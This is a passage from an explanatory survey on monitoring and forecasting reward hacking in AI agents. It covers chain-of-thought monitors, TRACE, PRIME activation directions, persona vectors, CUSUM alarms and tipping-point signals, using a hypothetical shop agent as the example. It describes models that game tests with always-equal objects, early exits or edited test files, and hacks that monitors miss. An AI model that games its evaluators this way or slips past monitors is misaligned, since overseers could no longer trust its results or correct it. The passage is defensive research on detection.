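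Baker and colleagues calculated the 95% figure by searching the records for code typical of two hacks they already knew about, so it doesn't show how many unknown hacks the monitor missed. They also trained a less advanced agent that could edit its own tests. The monitor's detection rate for that agent approached 100% as the agent's reasoning became more open about cheating, so the monitor was less sensitive early in training, when a warning would have been more useful. Written reasoning may also omit information that the model has.

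The evidence from 2026 is encouraging but thin. *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings* (2026) tests successive checkpoints of two open models that other researchers had trained to hack rewards. The test nudged the models to switch software libraries in a coding task, and a monitor looked for signs of the nudge in their reasoning. For GPT-OSS, the monitor detected 88% to 94% of the switches, with no substantial decline over training. For the smaller OLMo model, it detected 75% both before training and 20 steps into it. The paper calls these results illustrative because it had few checkpoints and small samples. The test also used nudges towards a library rather than reward hacks.

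Finding hacks may no longer be the main bottleneck. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, cite a 2026 report from Anthropic that hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. A monitor can also lose its value if developers use its verdicts as a training penalty. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) studies this practice.

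### Measuring how much reasoning an answer needs

Some hacks leave no trace in the reasoning. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) trained models on mathematics problems with a scoring program that accepted any negative number as correct. The models learned to work through each problem as usual and then put a minus sign in front of the answer. A monitor detected nothing odd in the reasoning. The monitors in the CHERRL experiments similarly missed half of the runs.

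Their test, called TRACE, relies on the fact that a shortcut usually takes less work than the real task. It cuts the model's reasoning off at several points, forces an answer each time, and records the average proxy reward. If $r(u)$ is the average reward after a share $u$ of the reasoning, the score is the area under the curve,

$$\int_0^1 r(u)\,du.$$

Suppose the test cuts the reasoning at 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100%. A model that solves the problem might earn average rewards of 0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 1, and score about 0.31. A model that copies a leaked answer might earn 0.7, 0.9, 1, 1 and 1, and score about 0.94. The test flags a response if its score exceeds the model's average score before training.

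In another version of the mathematics task, the correct answer appeared in the prompt disguised as the problem's ID number. Wang, Joshi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 3B on this version and compared detection methods by F1 score. TRACE came close to 1.0, while a 72-billion-parameter monitor levelled off near 0.7. On programming problems with the solution in the prompt, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter monitor scored below 0.1. When only a quarter of the mathematics prompts contained the answer, TRACE still scored above 0.8.

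The two methods have different strengths. When the researchers replaced a leaked answer with a small calculation, such as 3 × 3 + 3 for 12, the model had to do the calculation in its reasoning, and the large monitor caught it. TRACE is better suited to shortcuts so easy that the model never mentions them. It can also help engineers find a loophole they don't know about. The researchers sorted responses into two groups by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it correctly identified the ID numbers. When they grouped the responses by the monitor's verdicts instead, the language model failed to identify them.

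TRACE detects reward hacking after it starts but does not forecast it. The score rose sharply once the model had started to hack and stayed low in a comparison model trained without the loophole. Reasoning length and KL divergence changed similarly in both models, so neither would have revealed the hacking. If the starting model already hacks, the threshold will be too high. If training teaches a model to reason at length about easy problems, its TRACE score will rise without any hacking.

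TRACE probably wouldn't help the shop much. The researchers say the method is meant for tasks that require reasoning, and an honest refund takes hardly any more reasoning than a dishonest one. As with the evaluator stress test, the shop would also need a reward model to stand in for its customers.

### An ability that grew before the hacking

The best evidence for an earlier signal comes from Beigi, Jin and Huang's *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (June 2026). They propose that a model learns something about its evaluator before it starts hacking often. They call this ability PRIME and divide it into three parts: judging whether a solution is correct, predicting whether the evaluator will accept it, and explaining how a wrong solution could pass.

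They trained Qwen2.5-Coder 14B with GRPO on about 3,200 programming problems. The proxy reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete set with three deliberate weaknesses. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit before a test failed, or add a file that changed how the tests ran. The gold score came from a complete set of tests that was not used in training. A solution counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the proxy tests and less than 0.1 on the gold tests.

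At each checkpoint, the researchers measured the three parts of PRIME in three ways. For the first, two other language models, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the reasoning that the model wrote during training, from 0 to 5 for each part. For the second, the same two models scored its answers to direct questions about a fixed set of solutions. The researchers asked, for example, whether there was a concrete way for a solution to pass a limited evaluator despite failing the task. After the researchers reduced each score to high or low, human checkers agreed with the scores on 92% of the 600 cases they examined.

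For the third measurement, they recorded the activations $h$ just before the model began to answer a direct question. They then defined a direction for each part of PRIME as a difference of two averages,

$$v = \bar h_{\text{high}} - \bar h_{\text{low}},$$

where the first average covers answers that scored 4 or 5 and the second covers answers that scored 0 or 1. At any checkpoint, the projection $v^\top h/\lVert v\rVert$ shows how far the activations lie along that direction. The directions distinguished high-scoring answers from the rest fairly well. On new examples, each ranked a random high-scoring answer above a random other answer between 85% and 90% of the time.

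The model's proxy pass rate climbed to 86%, while its gold pass rate peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%. Sustained hacking, which Beigi and colleagues defined as a hack rate of at least 25% at two checks in a row, began near step 164. All three parts of PRIME had appeared by then. The table shows when each part crossed its onset threshold, which was 0.25 for the direct answers.

| Part of PRIME | Activations (step) | Direct answers (step) |
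|---|---|---|
| Judging correctness | 22 | 27 |
| Predicting the evaluator | 43 | 47 |
| Explaining the exploit | 96 | 103 |

The model's reasoning revealed less than direct questions did, omitting about a third of the exploit explanations that those questions produced. The way it reasoned about known hacks also changed. At step 40, it argued in 82% of cases that they were correct solutions. By step 200, it did so in 14%, and in 74% it acknowledged that the output was wrong.

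Correctness assessment rose 137 steps before sustained hacking, but this long lead may not be useful, because a model learning to program should get better at judging programs whether or not it will ever cheat. Exploit explanation is more specific to hacking, and it still came about 60 steps early.

### Forecasts for checkpoints that looked clean

For forecasting, Beigi and colleagues combined the three parts into one number. They took a fixed set $D$ of known hacks and calculated the share for which the model's direct answers scored at least 4 on correctness ($C$), the evaluator ($P$) and the exploit ($E$):

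$$\Phi_t = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{i \in D} \mathbf{1}\,[\,C_{i,t} \ge 4,\ P_{i,t} \ge 4,\ E_{i,t} \ge 4\,].$$

This score passed 0.35 near step 124, about 40 steps before sustained hacking. Higher scores were followed sooner by sustained hacking, which was more than 60 steps away at a score of 0.15 but began within about 20 steps at 0.55.

Both the score and the hack rate rise during training, so the score might add no information beyond the current hack rate. To check, the researchers took 200 checkpoints from before the onset, sorted them by both measures, and recorded the hack rate 20 steps after each one.

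| PRIME score | Hack rate now below 5% | Now 5% to 15% | Now 15% to 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Medium | 18% | 31% | 48% |
| High | 37% | 56% | 63% |

Checkpoints that looked clean but had high PRIME scores went on to hack more than checkpoints with low scores that were already hacking 15% to 30% of the time, so the current hack rate alone would have flagged the wrong checkpoints.

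The comparison holds the current hack rate fixed but not the training step. In a set-up where hacking reliably begins around step 164, an engineer could make a decent forecast from the step number alone. A high score may partly indicate a later checkpoint. A fairer test would compare checkpoints from the same step, or runs that start hacking at very different times.

The researchers also asked every saved checkpoint unrelated questions and measured how often the answers were misaligned. Across checkpoints, the PRIME score and the misalignment rate had a rank correlation of 0.87, and PRIME rose about 45 steps before the misalignment rate did. This fits the earlier evidence that reward hacking can lead to wider misbehaviour, though two quantities that both rise during training will correlate even if they are unrelated.

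### Changing the reward and removing the directions

If PRIME were only a memory of particular tricks, it should be of little use when those tricks stop working. Beigi and colleagues copied the model at about step 180, when its hack rate was 40% and its PRIME score was 0.74. They then continued training under different rewards without telling the model.

In three copies, the researchers fixed two of the three weaknesses. The model moved to the remaining weakness, which accounted for 85% to 91% of the hacks in each copy, and 60 steps later the hack rate for that weakness was between 49% and 61%. The model's ability to explain the remaining exploit rose 12 to 17 steps before its use of that exploit did. The original warning was 40 steps, so teams that fix exploits one at a time may get much less warning of the next one.

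When another copy trained on the gold score, its hack rate fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but its PRIME score stayed around 0.73. When the researchers restored the flawed reward after 80 steps, sustained hacking returned in 22 steps; it had taken 164 the first time. Only random rewards brought the PRIME score back down to about 0.15.

The gold-score copy also shows a problem with using PRIME as an alarm. At a threshold of 0.35, the alarm would have sounded through 80 steps of mostly honest behaviour. The score indicates what the model can exploit, but whether it does so depends on the reward. The shop could treat a high score as a reason to check its rewards carefully before each change, but not as proof that the agent is about to misbehave.

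To find out whether the activation directions play any part in the hacking, the researchers removed them as the model worked. At a chosen layer, they replaced the activations $h$ with

$$h' = h - \alpha\,\frac{v^\top h}{\lVert v\rVert^2}\,v,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength. When $\alpha$ is 1, this deletes everything that lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. Removing all three directions lowered the hack rate by 26 percentage points, more than removing random ones did. Programming accuracy without an evaluator hardly changed, falling from 0.61 to 0.59, whereas removing a direction associated with successful coding cut it to 0.44.

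So the directions affect the behaviour, but deleting them also reduced the number of partly correct solutions that passed the proxy tests, and more programs failed. Beigi and colleagues present the result as evidence that the directions play a causal role, not as a clean fix.

### How far the PRIME result reaches

The study covers only programming tasks with automatic tests, and three exploits that the researchers chose in advance. They repeated the experiment with other models and found a similar pattern. A model with 1.5 billion weights ended with a PRIME score of 0.10 and a hack rate of 8%, while one with 7 billion reached 0.62 and 48%. Base models from the Llama and OLMo families gave results close to those of the 7-billion-weight Qwen model. The results don't show what would happen with customer ratings, which can depend on the customer's mood.

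The 40-step lead depends on two thresholds. Beigi and colleagues call the PRIME threshold of 0.35 descriptive, meaning they didn't fix it in advance and test it on new runs, though they report the same order of events with nearby values. The 25% threshold for hacking is high, so a team that defines onset as 2% would have had a shorter warning. In the paper's example, the model had already submitted one of the exploits at step 40, so PRIME preceded frequent hacking but not the first hack.

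To calculate the score, engineers also need solutions known to pass the proxy and fail the gold test. The shop could collect a hundred old conversations with unjustified refunds by checking courier records. It couldn't do this for a trick nobody has discovered, although the activation directions carried over fairly well from some exploits to others.

Nobody could have used the activation directions at step 96 of that run, also because of timing. The researchers built them from the checkpoint at step 200, after the hacking had started, and then applied them to earlier checkpoints. An engineer would need to take the directions from an earlier run, and that extra work may gain little, since the activations moved only four to seven steps before the direct answers.

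A stronger starting model may also make the score less informative. The direct questions invite the model to look for an exploit, and a model that programs well can find one even if it would not use it. The instruction-trained Llama 3 8B had the highest PRIME score of the models compared, 0.82, but hacked less (48%) than the other instruction-trained models. If a model could answer all three questions well from the start, its score would already be high and would not indicate when hacking might begin.

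No independent group appears to have replicated the result yet. The closest competing approach, SimHack, is meant to forecast the onset of hacking before training starts. Deng and colleagues collected 325 training runs on programming problems with known loopholes, using models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion weights. They found that the initial hack rate doesn't determine when hacking takes over, and that runs with identical setups can differ substantially.

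Their simulator tracks the probabilities of a correct answer, a hack and anything else for each training problem. It repeatedly draws simulated answers and adjusts the probabilities by rules fitted to earlier runs. After fitting it to ten runs of the small model, they used it to predict the larger model's onset, the step at which half of the answers are hacks, under eight new training plans. The predicted median onset was off by 11.3%, compared with 23.5% for an estimate from five real runs of the same plan. They also used the simulator to find orders of the training problems that allowed 96.6% more training before hacking took over.

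SimHack needs a reliable hack detector and earlier runs on the same problems, so it wouldn't reveal an unknown hack either. Beigi and colleagues measured PRIME's 40-step lead on trajectories averaged over several runs. If identical runs vary as much as Deng and colleagues found in the SimHack paper, the warning in any single run could be much shorter or longer.

### Directions for character traits

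*Persona vectors* apply the same difference of averages to broad traits. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the method starts from a plain description of a trait, such as sycophancy, and extracts a direction automatically. Researchers instruct a model to display the trait in one set of answers and suppress it in another, then subtract the average activations of the second set from those of the first. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), for example, generated 100 answers per trait, from 20 questions and five wordings of the instruction.

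Suppose the shop's agent has an average projection of 2 on the sycophancy direction at launch and 3 a month later. The rise suggests the agent has become more sycophantic, even if its replies still look normal. Engineers can also weaken the trait without retraining by subtracting some of the direction from its activations while the agent works.

According to *Where is the Mind?* (2026), the original work on persona vectors covered evil, sycophancy and hallucination, and found that the vectors could be used to predict and control the changes in character that narrow fine-tuning causes. Predicting how far a model's character will shift is useful for choosing training data, but the shop needs to predict when a failure will begin.

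A direction may also miss some forms of its trait. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026) tested probes on two small Llama models and found that sycophancy, unlike deception, fell into two clusters. Probes trained on one cluster worked well within it and poorly on the other. A shop that built its direction from examples of flattery might therefore not notice that the agent had begun to agree with false claims about deliveries.

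Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, built a probe for reward hacking itself. They took three models of 7 to 8 billion weights and fine-tuned one version of each on only ordinary examples and another on only examples of reward hacking. They prepared the data with a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that re-expresses activations as a list of features, few of which are active at once, and trained a linear classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then applied the classifier to versions trained on a mix of both kinds of examples.

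With only 5% hacking examples in the mix, the F1 score was 0.91 for Falcon, 0.90 for Qwen and 0.76 for Llama, measured against GPT-4o's verdicts on the answers. The researchers describe the signal as early, meaning early within a single response. In Llama the signal was highest near the start of the reasoning and then faded, while in Qwen it grew towards the end. A developer could use such a probe to stop a bad answer before a customer sees it, but not to predict whether a later checkpoint will hack.

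Harmless training can change a model's internal representations almost as much as harmful training. Puri and Prakash (2026), in *Compression Precedes, Content Decides*, fine-tuned a reward model to prefer harmful advice on one subject, and measured the angle between its internal representations of sound and harmful answers. The angle shrank from 27.6 degrees to about 4. It shrank by almost the same amount when they trained the reward model to prefer polite medical advice instead. After the harmful training, the model preferred the harmful answer in 88% to 98% of test pairs, compared with fewer than 10% after the politeness training. An alarm based on the angle alone could not have distinguished the two cases, but the direction in which the representations turned, relative to the direction that determines the reward, did distinguish them.

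### Can geometry reveal a coming shift?

Some researchers look for general signs of an abrupt change instead of a particular trait. *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) reports that Arnold and Lörch (2025) found a peak in the size of the gradient well before a fine-tuned model began to behave badly. Monitoring gradient size would take little extra computation, since training software already records it. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports no clear peak in Qwen2.5 14B, apart from a spurious one at around step 200.

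The *local learning coefficient*, usually written $\lambda$, has more theory behind it. It measures how complex a solution is by how precisely the network's weights have to be set. If $V(\varepsilon)$ is the volume of nearby weight settings that perform within $\varepsilon$ of the current solution, then for small $\varepsilon$, and leaving out a logarithmic factor,

$$V(\varepsilon) \propto \varepsilon^{\lambda}.$$

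If a network has a single weight $w$ and its error is $w^2$, the range of weights that keep the error within the tolerance $\varepsilon$ has a width of $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$, so $\lambda$ is 1/2. If the error is $w^4$, the width is $2\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and $\lambda$ is 1/4. Making the tolerance 10,000 times stricter shrinks the first range 100-fold and the second only 10-fold. The second solution is simpler in this sense because its weight can be less precise. In a large network, researchers estimate $\lambda$ by changing the weights slightly and measuring how much worse the network performs on average.

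Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, extended the theory to reinforcement learning. In an idealised version of learning, an agent balances its regret $G$, here the shortfall from the best possible reward, against complexity. After $n$ episodes, it favours the solution with the lowest value of

$$nG + \lambda \log n.$$

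The agent can settle on a simple but mediocre solution at first, because $\log n$ matters more when $n$ is small. If a better solution lowers regret by $\delta G$ but raises complexity by $\delta\lambda$, the agent switches to it when $n/\log n$ reaches $\delta\lambda/\delta G$, and the switch can be sudden.

The experiment used a simulated mouse looking for cheese in a small grid, where the cheese was in the top left corner more often than anywhere else. At first the mouse moved up or left at random. Later it headed for the corner, passing through the cheese if the cheese lay on the way. Finally it went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Across 25 trained agents, the average $\lambda$ was 28 in the first phase, 126 in the second and 329 in the third, and it rose rapidly at the transitions.

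With $\delta\lambda = 98$, as between the first two phases, and an assumed $\delta G$ of 0.1, the formula would give a switch at about 8,900 episodes. But to calculate this in advance, an engineer would need to know the regret and complexity of a solution the agent hasn't found yet. The theory also describes an idealised learner, and we don't yet know how closely ordinary training follows it.

So far the coefficient has described changes as they happened, and in this experiment the changes were improvements. No published study appears to have used it to predict a harmful change. Elliott and colleagues argue that the same preference for simple solutions could favour reward hacking, and they point out that a mouse whose training stopped in the second phase would have learned to seek the corner instead of the cheese. But they calculated regret from the agent's training reward. If the shop did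 the same with its star ratings, a switch to unjustified refunds would count as a fall in regret, and a jump in $\lambda$ could accompany a new trick just as easily as a better way to find lost parcels.

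## How quickly can an alarm sound, and when is it too late?

Every indicator gives the shop a series of noisy numbers, and someone has to decide when they have changed enough to raise an alarm. Suppose staff check a random sample of conversations against the courier's records and normally find a serious failure in 1% of them, but this week they found 2%. The agent may have learned a harmful behavior, or the staff may have drawn an unlucky sample. More data would settle the question, but the agent keeps serving customers in the meantime. Statisticians call this problem *sequential change detection*, and they have worked out roughly the shortest average delay that any alarm rule can achieve.

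### Adding up the evidence

The standard rule is the *cumulative sum*, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability of an observation $x$ while the agent behaves normally, and $p_1(x)$ its probability after the change. Starting from zero, CUSUM keeps a running score,

$$S_t = \max(0,\ S_{t-1} + \ell_t), \quad \text{where } \ell_t = \ln\frac{p_1(x_t)}{p_0(x_t)},$$

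and raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. The increment $\ell_t$ is the *log-likelihood ratio*, which is positive when an observation fits the changed agent better than the normal one. The score never drops below zero, so a long run of good conversations can't build up credit that would hide later failures.

Suppose the shop wants to detect a rise in the failure rate from 1% to 3%. Each failed conversation adds $\ln(0.03/0.01) = 1.10$ to the score, and each good one subtracts $\ln(0.99/0.97) = 0.02$. While the failure rate is 1%, the score tends to fall and mostly stays near zero. At 3%, it climbs by an average of 0.013 per checked conversation. This average is the KL divergence of the new distribution from the old one:

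$$D = 0.03\ln\frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.97\ln\frac{0.97}{0.99} \approx 0.0132.$$

Let $\gamma$ be the average number of checked conversations between false alarms. The shop can achieve this by setting $h = \ln\gamma$, and the average detection delay is then approximately

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{D}.$$

*Window-Limited CUSUM for Sequential Change Detection* (2022) explains that no rule with equally rare false alarms can improve on this ratio when $\gamma$ is large. The delay is an average that assumes the worst possible data before the change, such as a lucky streak that has just reset the score to zero.

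### Seventeen nights of refunds

If the shop accepts one false alarm per 100,000 checked conversations, $\ln\gamma$ is 11.5 and the delay is about 875 checked conversations. The agent handles 1,000 conversations a night and the staff check one in twenty, so the alarm sounds after about 17,500 conversations, or seventeen to eighteen nights. About 525 of those conversations failed, 350 more than usual.

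The figure of 875 is an approximation. *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019) gives an upper limit on the delay that includes an extra term for the variability of the evidence. In this example, this term is 209, so the average delay is at most about 1,084 checked conversations.

Accepting more false alarms saves little time, because the delay depends only on the logarithm of $\gamma$. With one false alarm per 10,000 checks instead of 100,000, the delay falls only from 875 to 700. The size of the change matters far more:

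| Failure rate rises from 1% to | Checked conversations before the alarm | Nights, at 50 checks a night |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 10,500 | 210 |
| 2% | 2,900 | 59 |
| 3% | 875 | 17.5 |
| 10% | 80 | 1.6 |

Each row assumes that the shop designed its rule for exactly that change. If it designed the rule for 3% and the rate rose to only 2%, the delay would be about 5,800 checks, twice the figure in the table. If the new rate were below about 1.8%, the score would tend to fall, and any alarm would be due to chance. The shop could run several CUSUMs for changes of different sizes, but their false alarms would add up.

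An agent uses a trick more and more often as training reinforces it. In the earlier calculation, the agent's refund trick passed the 2% onset level on night 93. Suppose other failures stay at 1% and the shop uses the rule designed for 3%. With 50 checks a night, the score would on average reach the threshold around night 98, five nights after onset, when the agent uses the trick in about one conversation in seven. If staff checked all 1,000 conversations, the alarm would come by about night 91, two nights before onset, even with the threshold raised to keep false alarms equally far apart in time.

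### From the formula to working detectors

Real detectors often take much longer than the minimum delay because nobody knows the two distributions. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) applied the theory to detecting where in an answer a language model starts making things up. Itkin used 33 measurements per token, including the model's confidence, and estimated their KL divergence at 3.5. With one false alarm per 100 tokens, the minimum delay would be $\ln(100)/3.5$, or about 1.3 tokens.

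The best detectors took 11 to 13 tokens to raise an alarm, counting only the hallucinations whose onset they caught, which were fewer than a third of the total. When Itkin included the misses, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The average hallucination lasted about 11 tokens, so many would have ended before the alarm. A plain CUSUM took 41 tokens on the onsets it caught, because it assumed the measurements were independent and normally distributed. The estimate of 3.5 depends on the same assumption, so the 1.3-token minimum may be too low.

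The usual way of testing a monitor can fail to show how late its alarm sounds. In *Detection Is Not Early Warning*, De Negri, Sartori and colleagues (2026) studied language models that get stuck repeating themselves until they run out of space. The researchers trained linear probes on the activations of three open models and set each alarm threshold so that about 5% of healthy responses would trigger it. They recorded whether the first alarm came before or after the repetition began.

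For one of the models, probes at every layer scored above 0.96 on the standard measure, AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor ranks a random failed response above a random healthy one. But the best layer's probe flagged seven times as many of the 256 tokens before the repetition began as the worst layer's. A rule that flagged any response reaching the length limit also had a nearly perfect AUROC, although it could never give a warning. On two of the models, the chosen probes gave their first alarm a median of 137 to 232 tokens before the repetition, but on the third they mostly reacted after it had started.

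These warnings come within a single response. Forecasting the failure of a whole training run seems harder. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) tested language models on the logs of 100 runs that later failed and 200 healthy ones, showing them only the log up to each checkpoint. The alarm thresholds allowed false alarms in one in five healthy runs. When given the most information, the models caught 22% to 36% of the failures in advance. Random alarms at the same rate would have caught up to about 20%, so the models added little.

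### Failures that nobody has seen yet

CUSUM needs failures to count, and the shop may never have seen its agent send a parcel to a thief. If the true rate of such failures is $p$, the chance of seeing none in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$, or approximately $e^{-pn}$. This is 5% when $pn$ is about 3. After $n$ trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is therefore about

$$\frac{3}{n},$$

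which statisticians call the *rule of three*. Fifty clean trials show only that the rate is probably below 6%. Showing that it is below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials, which would keep the shop's staff busy for 600 nights at 50 checks a night.

The rule also assumes that every trial tests the same agent. Suppose engineers run ten simulated thefts a night and see no failures in 30 nights. The 300 trials suggest that the average failure rate over the month was below 1%. But only ten tested tonight's checkpoint, and ten clean trials are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 26%. (The approximation $3/n$ is less accurate for small samples and gives 30%.) The older results help only if the engineers can assume that the last few updates changed little, which is what the test was supposed to check.

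### Looking at the data every night

An ordinary statistical test is designed for a single look at the data. If engineers test each night's conversations separately and accept a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, they have a 79% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. If they instead retest all the data collected so far each night, they will get fewer false alarms, but they will still eventually get one if they continue indefinitely.

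Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, recommends *anytime-valid* methods, which keep their guarantees however often people look and whenever they decide to stop. One such method works like a bet against the claim that the failure rate is still 1%. The shop starts with an imaginary stake of one euro and multiplies it by 3 after each failed conversation and by 0.98 after each good one. If the rate really is 1%, the average multiplier is

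$$0.01 \times \frac{0.03}{0.01} + 0.99 \times \frac{0.97}{0.99} = 1,$$

so the bet is fair and the shop can't expect to make money. A result called Ville's inequality says that a fair bet starting at one euro has at most a 5% chance of *ever* reaching 20 euros. The shop can therefore check the stake after every conversation and raise an alarm at 20 euros. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) uses betting to monitor streams of data such as text.

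The multipliers are the same likelihood ratios that CUSUM adds up as logarithms, but CUSUM also resets its score to zero whenever it would fall below zero. Resetting removes the lifetime guarantee, so CUSUM will eventually produce a false alarm, but it also lets CUSUM detect a late change sooner. Without resets, the stake after 10,000 checked conversations at a failure rate of 1% would be so small that the agent could fail 3% of the time for another 7,000 checks before the stake reached 20 euros. Lifetime guarantees are therefore better suited to a trial with a fixed purpose, such as deciding whether to release a checkpoint, than to monitoring an agent for years.

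### When normal behaviour keeps moving

These methods compare the agent with a known normal state, but what is normal changes as the agent learns. Its refund rate might rise because it has become better at recognising lost parcels, and a CUSUM based on the launch figures would raise an alarm even though the agent had improved.

*When Rank Rises as LLMs Degrade* (2026) tested alarms by training a small Qwen model with deliberate faults, such as duplicated data or a learning rate that was too high. The alarms sounded within 10 to 60 steps, but gave no useful lead over measuring how well the model predicted a fixed text. They also sounded falsely in all three healthy test runs, although the thresholds were 12 to 20 standard deviations from normal. The researchers had estimated the normal variation within each run, but chance differences between healthy runs were larger.

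An alternative is a baseline that adapts, such as a weighted average of recent nights, but an alarm that uses one can miss harm that builds slowly. If the data in the baseline are 30 nights old on average, and the refund rate rises by 0.05 percentage points a night, the baseline trails the current rate by 30 × 0.05 = 1.5 points. An alarm set to sound at a difference of two points would never sound, even though the refund rate would rise by 18 points in a year. With a fixed baseline, the alarm would sound after 40 nights, but a legitimate two-point rise would also set it off.

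The shop could use both baselines and have someone investigate when only the fixed one raises an alarm. It could also choose measurements whose correct value doesn't change over time. The right answer to a simulated thief is the same every month, so a retention test doesn't need an adaptive baseline. For refunds, the baseline can be a frozen checkpoint that serves some of the customers, because a courier strike would affect both agents. The frozen agent may look worse over time, though, because it is out of date.

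The simple formulas also treat conversations as independent, though they depend on one another. If one fraud ring opens a dozen chats on the same evening, CUSUM may count a single cause as a dozen independent pieces of evidence. Xie suggests modelling how each score depends on the previous ones, and notes that after a real change, engineers may have to suspend the old guarantees and rebuild them.

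### When the alarm comes too late

An abrupt change is easy to detect but hard to predict. Suppose an update makes the agent misuse refunds in half of its conversations. The CUSUM designed for 3% would need about 21 checks, less than half a night's work for the staff, but by then over 200 customers would have had a bad conversation. The lead time is negative however good the statistics are. Pan and colleagues saw abrupt shifts like this between small and large simulated agents. An internal signal that moves earlier could help if engineers measure it often enough. PRIME's 40-step lead could disappear if they tested a checkpoint only every 50 steps.

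Counting also fails when a single act does irreversible damage. In the shop's example, CUSUM needs at least 11 failures before it can raise an alarm. If the agent posts the whole customer database online, the first failure is already a disaster, so a lower threshold wouldn't help. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* suggests learning from close calls, such as a car that misses another by inches. The shop could count how often another system blocks the agent as it prepares to export customer data. Plaut presents learning from close calls as an open problem, partly because a close call and a catastrophe can look very similar to the agent.

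If nobody measures a harm, no alarm will ever sound for it. The couriers' lost bonuses don't change the shop's records, so the records have the same distribution before and after the harm, $D$ is zero, and the delay $\ln(\gamma)/D$ is infinite. Late measurements are better than none, but their lateness adds to the delay. If fraud reports arrive after two months, a monitor that relies on them can't respond to tonight's fraud for at least 60 nights.

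### Do systems become unsteady before they tip?

Some researchers hope to predict abrupt changes from general signs of instability. When certain systems approach a tipping point, they recover more slowly from small disturbances, a phenomenon called *critical slowing down*. A simple model of a system near its resting state is

$$x_{t+1} = a\,x_t + \varepsilon_t,$$

where $x_t$ is the distance from that state, $\varepsilon_t$ is random noise and $a$ is the share of a disturbance that remains after one step. The correlation between successive values is $a$, and their variance is the variance of the noise divided by $1-a^2$. If $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, a disturbance takes 6.6 steps instead of one to shrink by half, and the variance roughly quadruples. If the shop's ratings were like this, they would swing more widely before a collapse and take longer to recover from each bad night.

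The evidence from other fields is mixed. The review *Network resilience* (2020) describes early warning signals before abnormal heart rhythms and before episodes of depression, including in one study that recorded emotions ten times a day for 239 days. It also notes that slowing down doesn't always indicate a coming transition in noisy biological systems. One negative result is *No evidence for critical slowing down prior to human epileptic seizures* (2019).

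Most of the relevant evidence from neural networks concerns *grokking*, in which a network memorises its training examples and much later abruptly learns the general rule. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (Xu, 2026) measured how much the result of two successive updates depends on their order in small networks learning artificial language tasks. This quantity rose well before the networks generalised. Increasing it sped up grokking by about 32% on one task and 50% on another, while suppressing the related weight changes delayed or prevented grokking. The signal therefore appears to be part of the process rather than just a side effect.

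*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) comes closer to the tipping-point idea. It uses a measure $\tilde H$ of how evenly a network's representations spread over different directions, and estimates the remaining time before grokking as

$$\Delta T = C(\tilde H - \tilde H^*)^{1.65},$$

where $C$ is a fitted constant and $\tilde H^*$ is a critical value. The formula explained about half of the variation in timing, and the average warning was about 12,000 steps, roughly half of the training budget. The paper calls this pattern consistent with critical slowing down. But the fit used only runs that eventually grokked, so it says nothing about false alarms. *ILDR* (2026) is less optimistic about related measures. It describes spectral measures of the weights as giving limited lead time, and notes that the overall size of the weights usually changes only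 at or after the transition.

Fluctuations can also build up before a sudden transition. *Grokking as a Variance-Limited Phase Transition* (2026) attributes the long wait before grokking to the time gradient variance takes to accumulate. It leaves open whether anything similar happens in large language models.

These results do not establish a tipping-point alarm for a learning agent. Grokking is an improvement rather than a harm, and the experiments used small networks and artificial tasks. No published experiment appears to have shown that an agent recovers more slowly from disturbances, or that its reward fluctuates more, before it starts to hack its reward or loses a safeguard.

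There is also a theoretical reason for doubt, because critical slowing down occurs when a stable state gradually loses its stability. In the calculation for the refund trick, the trick-free state was never stable, because every use of the trick earned extra stars and made the next use slightly more likely. The agent had no stable state to return to, so its recovery couldn't slow down. Changing the learning rate or the number of conversations per update could also produce false signs of instability, since it can change the fluctuations without making any failure more likely.

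### Asking for help before acting

Before an irreversible act, the agent needs a warning based on its current situation, not on a record of past failures. Trial and error can't provide this warning, because if one of two untried actions leads to lasting success and the other to lasting disaster, the agent can't tell which is which without trying one.

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) studied what changes when the agent can ask a *mentor*, such as an experienced member of the shop's staff. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees a situation $x_t$ and either acts or asks the mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff $\mu_t$ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened before. The chance of surviving all the rounds is the product of the payoffs, so an agent that takes a one-in-10,000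 risk 10,000 times has only a 37% chance of survival. The agent never sees the payoffs and can learn only from the mentor.

The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of survival minus its own:

$$R_T = \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{mentor}} - \prod_{t=1}^{T}\mu_t^{\text{agent}}.$$

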